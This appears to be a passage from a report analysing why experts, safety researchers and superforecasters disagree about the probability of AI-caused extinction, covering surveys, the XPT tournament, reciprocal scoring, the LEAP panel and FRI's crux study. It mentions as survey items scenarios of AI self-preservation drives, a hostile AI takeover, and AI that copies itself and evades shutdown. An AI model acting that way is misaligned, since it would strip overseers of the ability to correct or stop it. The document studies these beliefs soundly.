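Field's correlations fit this explanation, but safety researchers may account for part of them, since they know the terms and are also worried. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them agreed that we can always turn an AI off. The safety researchers' average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If seven of the 26 were safety researchers, about four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. That is still well below 41%, but much of the gap would close if two or three more of them had agreed.

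Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of knowing the argument. About 37% of Field's respondents knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, yet 51% agreed with one of its main predictions, that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs. Many of those who agreed must have come across the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves.

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and found a similar link. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, those who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more likely to accept two standard arguments for worrying about advanced AI. The 2023 ESPAI gave weak evidence of a similar link.

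The audience at the Harvard event did not show this pattern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the event, people who had heard little about the arguments gave much the same estimates as those who had heard a great deal or considered themselves experts. This counts against the idea that people become worried mainly by hearing more arguments. But everyone in the sample had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newcomers who attend such a talk are probably more worried than most newcomers, which could hide a real effect of familiarity.

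All of these comparisons use data from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether learning led to worry or worry led people to read more. Experiments that give arguments to randomly chosen people can separate the two, at least for short-term effects. Field tried this with short readings and found no significant change.

### Choosing the field

People who already think AI is dangerous have more reason to work on AI safety. If this explains the gap in estimates, future safety researchers should give higher probabilities than their classmates before studying the subject, and their estimates should change little afterwards.

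*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies this argument to AI researchers as a whole. It holds that people enter the field partly because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably fear the change will be for the worse. It also suggests that worry about AI draws people into forecasting. The Harvard paper mentions that people who choose a career in AI may instead give lower estimates, since someone who expected AI to kill everyone might well refuse to build it.

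The direction is clearer among safety leaders. In an online discussion of the 2026 results, one commenter argued that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to see AI safety as pressing, and so less likely to become leaders in it. People who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would probably not attend a summit on existential security. A comment under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares quoting safety researchers on this question to citing philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, as evidence that most philosophers do. The comparison is a good reason not to treat safety leaders as typical experts, but it does not show that they are wrong, since people can choose a career because they worry about a risk and still judge that risk correctly.

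Gates found that researchers rarely worried about AI risk unless they thought AGI would happen. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that 51% of respondents to the UCL survey thought AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Nearly all the safety leaders expected AGI within 20 years. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Expecting AGI may therefore influence who enters the field but explain little of the disagreement within it.

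Views may also vary by speciality within AI. Gates found more sympathy for the arguments among people working on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, and less interest in safety research among people in computer vision, but warns that most of these comparisons are too noisy to trust. A firmer result was that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. This fits poorly with the view that only people on the fringes of the field are worried, but it does not show why the difference exists.

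To measure the effect of choosing the field, researchers would have to question students before they specialise and follow them for several years. The closest evidence so far is a retrospective question in the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers. In that survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability of one scenario, a rapid world takeover by a single hostile AI, since their first year in the field. This does not necessarily mean they had become less worried, because the survey asked how likely each scenario was assuming that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. Someone who had come to think other routes to disaster more likely would lower this number without becoming more optimistic.

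### Colleagues and shared numbers

Colleagues may also influence one another's estimates. If so, people in the same organisation should give similar estimates, estimates should differ between organisations even when their staff know the same arguments, and new employees' estimates should move towards the office average.

The gap between MIRI and the other organisations fits the first two predictions. The same gap would appear if MIRI hired people who were already pessimistic, or if only pessimists applied. Nobody has published estimates from the same employees before and after they joined.

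The field as a whole has not settled on a number. If it had, researchers in it should have been able to predict the results of the 2021 survey, but two who tried were wrong in opposite directions. The survey's author predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance of a drastically worse future from unsolved safety problems. Among the 19 respondents who best fitted that description, 58% did. Another researcher predicted a median of 6% for the first question, but the actual median was 20%.

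Researchers also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. In the 2020 survey, 64% of respondents gave at least three of the scenarios a probability of 10% or less, but each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The answers varied this much even though respondents' median confidence in them was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, low enough that they might have been expected to defer to their colleagues.

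There is some direct evidence that people borrow each other's views, though it concerns when AGI will arrive rather than how dangerous it will be. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said whose judgement they relied on for AI timelines. The most common answers were themselves and one other person. If many people rely on the same person, their estimates are not independent, and their average provides less information than the number of respondents suggests.

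### Motives at work

A job can give people a reason to overstate or understate the danger. Safety organisations need donors to think the problem is serious, while AI companies need customers and regulators to trust their products. If employment shaped people's estimates, those at safety organisations should give the highest and those at AI companies the lowest, and estimates should change when people change jobs.

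In the 2021 survey, respondents from OpenAI averaged about 21% on the second question, against 80% at MIRI. The explanation predicts this gap, but recruitment could account for it equally well. Comparisons of companies with universities give mixed results. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI. In the 2022 ESPAI, people in industry were more worried about AI risk than academics were, and Gates found no large difference between the two groups.

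The motive for giving a high estimate need not be financial. One safety researcher admitted in the discussion of the 2021 results that high estimates made their work seem more important. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a high p(doom) as a signal of commitment to the cause, much as King does. Neither remark shows how much such motives change the estimates.

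### Who gives a number

Averages include only people who agree to answer, and those who find the whole subject absurd have little reason to do so. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, is the best-known example. TechSpot reports that when the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S."

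LeCun has not entirely refused to give an estimate. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, gives his estimate as "less likely than an asteroid" in its *List of p(doom) values*, and Field cites a 2023 post in which he gave less than 1%. An upper limit or a comparison with an asteroid is hard to average with other people's percentages. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argued the sceptical side with LeCun in a public debate, said there that dangerous AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future. *Munk AI debate* notes that she did not say how many years that was.

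Leaving out sceptics can greatly raise a median. Suppose ten people give numbers with a median of 20%, and nine others decline but would have said less than 1%. The median of all 19 would be the lowest of the ten published numbers. The p(doom) values that one person collected from podcasts about AI safety ranged from 10% to 99%, but the compiler acknowledged that sceptics rarely appear on such shows and tend to dispute the premise when they do.

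Several such filters affected the safety leaders' 25%. The summit's organisers chose whom to invite, the guests chose whether to attend and fill in the survey, and the published results include only answers that respondents agreed to share. One critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter named MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development among the groups distinct from the summit's core community, and including more of them would probably have raised the median.

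Some worried people also understate their estimates. After two conversations, one researcher noticed that they had given unusually low probabilities for powerful AI within ten years because they thought high ones would put the other person off. The same researcher gave their real view, 65%, in the 2020 survey, but felt uneasy because they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. The person who ran the 2021 survey suggested that calling a risk small but worth attention makes someone sound like a sober scientist, while calling it likely makes them sound like a crackpot.

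If this reluctance were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements. The 2021 survey did produce a higher average than most estimates individuals had published. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower averages, which reluctance alone cannot explain.

In 2021, the 17 respondents who withheld their employer averaged 45% on the second question, compared with 28% for those who named an employer other than MIRI. Greater privacy may have made them more candid, but some of them may also have worked at MIRI. The survey went to 17 people at MIRI, and only five respondents, who averaged 80%, said they worked there. If five or six of the unnamed respondents also worked at MIRI and averaged 80%, they would account for the whole difference.

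## Forecasting tournaments in which experts and superforecasters disagreed

FRI's tournament, the XPT, ran from June to October 2022. Participants wrote down the reasons for their estimates, argued with one another for months and could earn money by persuading others. A survey on AI risk, by contrast, usually takes a few minutes, and respondents never have to defend their numbers to someone who disagrees. The XPT hardly brought estimates closer together, which suggests that they don't differ mainly because people answer hastily or haven't heard the other side's case.

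### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants, but FRI's publications give different numbers for each group. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of forum posts, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. FRI's full report lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which is almost certainly right. Its breakdown of the experts adds up to 80: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. The published data also contain forecasts of extinction caused by AI from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 listed in the forum posts.

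FRI looked for experts at university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. It then chose the most qualified of several hundred applicants, so the experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists tend to worry about AI, so recruitment may account for part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

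*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts for another round of debate, and everyone then submitted individual forecasts again. The tournament had 59 questions, many covering several dates, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them.

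FRI paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and who accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. It also gave everyone background material, which for AI risk included seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Because both groups saw the same list, it cannot alone explain why they disagreed, but it makes the XPT a poor test of what people would have said without seeing anyone else's number.

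### Medians and the spread behind them

The main AI question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, median | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates was largest for 2100 in percentage points and for 2030 as a ratio. The superforecasters also put the danger later, placing about 92% of their probability for the century after 2050, compared with 63% for the experts.

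Estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 varied far more within each group than between the two medians. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and several answered exactly zero. Of the 29 AI experts who answered, two gave extremely low estimates, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Even without the zeros and the most extreme 5% at each end, estimates across all participants ran from about 1 in a million to 37%.

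Superforecasters disagreed widely around their median estimate of 0.38%. Half of them gave a lower number, often lower by many orders of magnitude, so a single superforecaster's estimate could have been very different from the median.

The participants' written arguments help explain the low estimates. Sceptics doubted that current methods would lead to AGI and pointed to earlier failed predictions of AI progress. They also thought it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and others argued that a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down remote villagers who posed no threat to it. Participants who were more worried pointed to the speed of recent progress, to pathogens that an AI might design or release, and to the economic pressure to hand control of important systems to AI.

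The argument about remote populations applies much more to extinction than to catastrophe, and the superforecasters' estimates reflected this difference. They gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, more than five times their estimate for extinction. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4%) but less likely to cause extinction (0.074%).

When FRI asked experts and superforecasters how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though the superforecasters' probability estimate was one-eighth of the experts'.

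### Why ordinary scoring barely punishes small errors

Tournaments normally discipline forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happens. The usual method, the Brier rule, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, subtracts the forecast and squares the difference. A lower score is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

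No forecaster can avoid the p(1 − p), which comes from chance. The cost of a wrong forecast is therefore (f − p)². Someone who reports 1% when the truth is 0.1% can expect to lose

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

Someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads loses 0.01 points, over 120 times as much as someone who makes the tenfold error about the remote risk. If each point were worth $1,000, the coin error would cost $10 and the tenfold error would cost eight cents, so few people would spend an afternoon researching the remote risk to avoid that loss.

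In their 2022 proposal for better tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic rule instead, under which a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. The tenfold error then lowers the score by 0.0067 and the coin error by 0.020, only three times as much. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the Brier penalty has an upper limit, so later successes can make up for it.

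Six superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. Neither scoring rule could penalize them if they were wrong, because nobody would be left to apply it.

### Reciprocal scoring

FRI therefore rewarded forecasts beyond 2030 through reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other forecasters instead of events. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following procedure:

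1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two independent teams.
2. Each forecaster studies the question and predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organiser compares each prediction with the other team's actual median and pays a larger prize the smaller the squared difference.

The method gives a result immediately, even for a question about the next century. It relies on forecasters expecting the other team to be competent and honest, because someone guessing what careful people will conclude can do little better than work out the answer carefully.

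Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can fail, as an example in the 2021 paper shows. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If everyone expects the others to say zero, nobody gains by saying anything else, so a lazy consensus can be stable. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group will always do the serious work, and believe that such work leads everyone to the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

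A forecaster may also know a fact that the other team does not, which gives them a reason to ignore that fact. Karger and Monrad's answer is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

In a randomised experiment in the same paper, people rewarded for predicting one another's forecasts were as accurate as people rewarded under an ordinary scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive to be accurate. The experiment used questions whose answers were soon known, so it does not show that the method produces accurate forecasts of extinction by 2100.

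In the XPT, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal score depended on the predictions. Someone who believed that AI had a 20% chance of causing extinction could write 20% and predict much lower medians for both groups without lowering their score. Asking for separate answers protects honesty better than asking for a single one, because participants don't have to hide unusual opinions to earn a bonus. But the payment gives them no direct incentive to make their own forecasts accurate.

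The XPT also violated the assumption that serious work leads everyone to the same answer. When forecasters split into two camps, a participant can score well by learning what each camp thinks, even if neither is right.

### Those who predicted others best

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.08% for AI extinction by 2050, compared with 1.1% for all AI experts, although that fifth was only about six people.

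If skill at predicting people correlates with skill at predicting events, these results favour the lower estimates. There is some evidence of this correlation for short-range questions but none for events many decades away.

Another explanation requires no difference in skill. People often assume that others think roughly as they do. Someone who puts AI extinction at 0.5% and assumes the superforecasters agree will come very close to their median of 0.38%, while someone who puts it at 20% and assumes the same will be far off. People with low estimates would then score well simply because most participants' estimates were low.

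The details somewhat support this explanation. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may have come from knowing their colleagues' habits rather than from knowing more about the future.

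### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months and thousands of forecasts, neither group had moved the other much, and even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing faint clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when events are unlikely to embarrass them. A forecast for 2100, unlike one for next year, cannot look foolish in the forecaster's lifetime.

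The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

Both findings fit the explanation, but each could have another cause. An unbiased person who expects dangerous AI to arrive around 2045 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry could come from the same projection that may explain the reciprocal scores. Disagreement also did not grow on every measure as forecasts looked further ahead. The ratio between the two groups' median forecasts of AI extinction fell from 200 for 2030 to 8 for 2100, and individual AI experts' forecasts also varied by more orders of magnitude for 2030 than for 2100.

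People can also fail to converge without reasoning badly. Suppose one person starts at 0.38% and another at 3%, and both accept that a new argument doubles the odds of extinction. They move to about 0.76% and 5.8%, so the second estimate is still nearly eight times the first. To converge, they would have to disagree about the argument's strength in a way that narrowed the gap, or treat each other's opinion as evidence. Superforecasters had little reason to defer to experts who they suspected had chosen their field because they were worried, nor did experts have much reason to defer to people who knew less about AI.

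#### Tired participants and thin debate

Several participants blamed the tournament itself. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The two groups met only after the tournament had been running for months, and posting in the joint discussions was optional. One participant, who spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for comments and by then had forgotten their reasoning. Another wanted live calls because they found written threads too slow for such complicated subjects.

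A superforecaster who was worried about AI thought 59 questions had spread the debate too thinly. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress was another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed.

Others complained about the quality of the participants. One said that FRI seemed to have wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment on a blog, and at least one other participant remembered good discussions in the later stages.

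Poor engagement probably made persuasion harder, but it is unlikely to be the only reason the disagreement persisted. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for a much more focused exchange, and the worried side still put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%, while the sceptical side put it at 0.12%.

The Unjournal commissioned several public reviews of the tournament report, including *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The reviewers wanted more statistical measures and tests. According to an AI-assisted comparison by The Unjournal, the version published in 2025 reflected some of their comments but left out several major suggestions, including the additional measures and tests.

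#### A general sense of danger

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which is hard to explain if the disagreement is only about AI. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how much they trust regulators to respond well to a new threat.

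Experts gave higher probabilities of extinction by 2100 than superforecasters did, by almost the same ratio for AI and nuclear war. For nuclear war, experts gave 0.55% and superforecasters 0.074%, a ratio of 7.4. For AI, the ratio was 7.9. FRI reports that the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but it measured the gap in percentage points, which is bound to be small when both estimates are small.

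A habit of answering with large or small numbers would produce the same correlation. Someone who writes 5% for every unlikely disaster will look generally pessimistic beside someone who writes 0.01%, even if the two are about equally worried. FRI could test this by checking whether people who give high estimates of extinction risk also overestimate deaths from lightning.

#### Whether the groups disagreed about AGI

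The superforecasters may have been less worried because they expected AGI later. After the tournament, FRI asked 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts to estimate the probability of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

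We cannot tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from expectations about AGI. The superforecasters' estimate was more than four times as high when the questions assumed AGI, but those questions did not require AI to cause the extinction, so respondents could also have counted pandemics and nuclear war. The middle row matches the 1% and 6% that superforecasters and experts had already given in the main tournament for extinction from any cause, so assuming AGI may not have changed their estimates at all.

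### What the first 38 answers show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date separately, had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

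| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but even they gave each result less than a 50% chance. On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress, and superforecasters were closer to the truth. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

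Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were much more accurate than the educated members of the public whom FRI had also surveyed, who would typically have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament. Individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending current trends. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and such rules do well on those. The median of many participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend.

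#### Why this does not settle the long-run dispute

The most direct evidence is that FRI found almost no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The results therefore give no reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more.

The questions closed within three years, whereas most of the AI extinction risk that superforecasters estimated falls after 2050. Predicting benchmark scores helps in estimating when powerful AI will arrive, but much less in judging whether it would want to harm people or whether people could stop it.

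The AI questions arguably should count for more than those about hydrogen, and the experts clearly did better on them. On each of the four, the ratio between the two groups' probabilities favours the experts' view of AI by a factor of two to four. Multiplying these ratios gives a factor of about 65, but this would be valid only if the results were independent. They are far from independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all four, so the real factor may be closer to that for a single question. It also applies only to the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, which is one part of their estimate of extinction.

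The timing of the results may also favor the experts. A forecast that AI will not reach some milestone by 2040 can be proved wrong as soon as AI reaches it, but a forecast that it will can't be proved wrong until 2040. Early results therefore reveal underestimates of progress sooner than overestimates. Still, the superforecasters' error was large, and those who gave a low estimate of extinction because they expected slow progress have good reason to raise it.

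More questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The two groups still disagree in newer studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which experts in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that within the next few years AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024.

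### A panel asked to predict its own opinion

In 2025 FRI began LEAP, a three-year project that tracks forecasts as AI changes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first full report on the project, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the general public. Unlike a single tournament, repeated surveys can show whether people change their minds as the evidence comes in.

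One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outdoes any human software engineer. FRI asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. It did not directly ask how likely each scenario was. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

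FRI first published these figures as probabilities, so the average expert appeared to see a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

Two panellists could both answer 30% and hold completely different views. One might be sure that progress will be mostly moderate but that 30% of the panel will still call it rapid, and so give almost no chance to a majority for "rapid". The other might see a 30% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone calls it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody does, and so give that majority a 30% chance.

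In early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A co-author of the report defended the question, arguing that asking about a future vote gives FRI a way to settle the forecasts and reward accurate ones. Reciprocal scoring has the same advantage, and the same risk that readers will mistake a prediction of opinions for a prediction of events.

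Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots make coffee in some homes. The author replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow", and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. That reply is reasonable for a vote, but such a broad category is more worrying for the estimates of catastrophe that FRI collected in 2026. Those estimates assumed slow or rapid progress, and two experts who disagree about what "slow" looks like are not really answering the same question.

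LEAP has since covered many other subjects. Its fourth wave, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), asked whether AI could speed up its own development. FRI summarised the fifth wave in February 2026, and the forecasting company Good Judgment then complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary had lost the nuance of the full report. The ninth wave asked about global catastrophes, authoritarianism and cybercrime, according to FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which reports on the tenth wave.

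The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, which was the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025. Repeating the question rules out changes in wording as an explanation for changes in the answers, but any flaw in the original wording remains.

During the dispute over the scenarios, the LEAP author said that the panel included tests of how wording and answer format affect its forecasts, and that results would follow. FRI does not seem to have published those results yet. They could show whether answer format affects experts and superforecasters nearly as much as the "1 in X" question affected the college graduates.

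## Persuasion experiments on estimates of AI risk

The XPT barely brought experts and superforecasters closer together, but it spread their attention over 59 questions. In April and May 2023, FRI tried a longer debate about AI alone, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and *Risk Analysis* later published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

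### Eight weeks of debate

FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the XPT, all of them had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists with good knowledge of AI, whom FRI expected to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

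This selection made large changes of mind less likely, because both groups came from the extremes and the sceptics had already spent months in the tournament debating the risk without becoming very worried.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. FRI gave the sceptics a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would substantially change their estimates.

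The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Humans losing control to AI would not count by itself.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
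|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The debate probably explains only part of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, gave the response of governments or the public to AI risk as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to pay attention. FRI had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so it can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the news.

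Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the groups still disagreed. At the end, the Forecasting Research Institute asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's case fairly well. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that the other side thought AI would be hard to align with human values. But a reader of the institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account left out an important argument made by the concerned group, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

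Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in one part of the report and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, since people can summarise an argument without fully understanding why others find it convincing. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said there was no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours, but the project's results don't rule it out.

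### How FRI scored a crux

A good crux has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the person's estimate if it did. FRI combined these two criteria in a measure called value of information.

It gives the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, equals her current one:

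0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

This must be true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent, because a person who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried. The average change is therefore always zero, and a useful score has to measure the size of the change in either direction. FRI's does so on a logarithmic scale. If p is the current estimate and q is the new one, the size of the change is

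D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The value of the crux is the average of D over the two possible answers, again weighted by their probabilities. For Alice this is 0.0045, using logarithms to base 10. FRI then compares it with the value of a perfect question, whose answer would make her certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's crux has about 2% of that value, similar to the best cruxes for the concerned group.

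A sceptic can't consistently expect their estimate to change much on average. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

### The cruxes that mattered most

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for longer forecasts on four questions. The table shows each group's median probability that an event will happen by 2030, and its median probability of catastrophe by 2100 if the event does. The starting medians for catastrophe were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

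| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
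| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If well-known alignment researchers became much less worried, the median sceptic would not change their estimate, while the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind by trusted people would signal important new evidence, rather than because participants would follow their peers.

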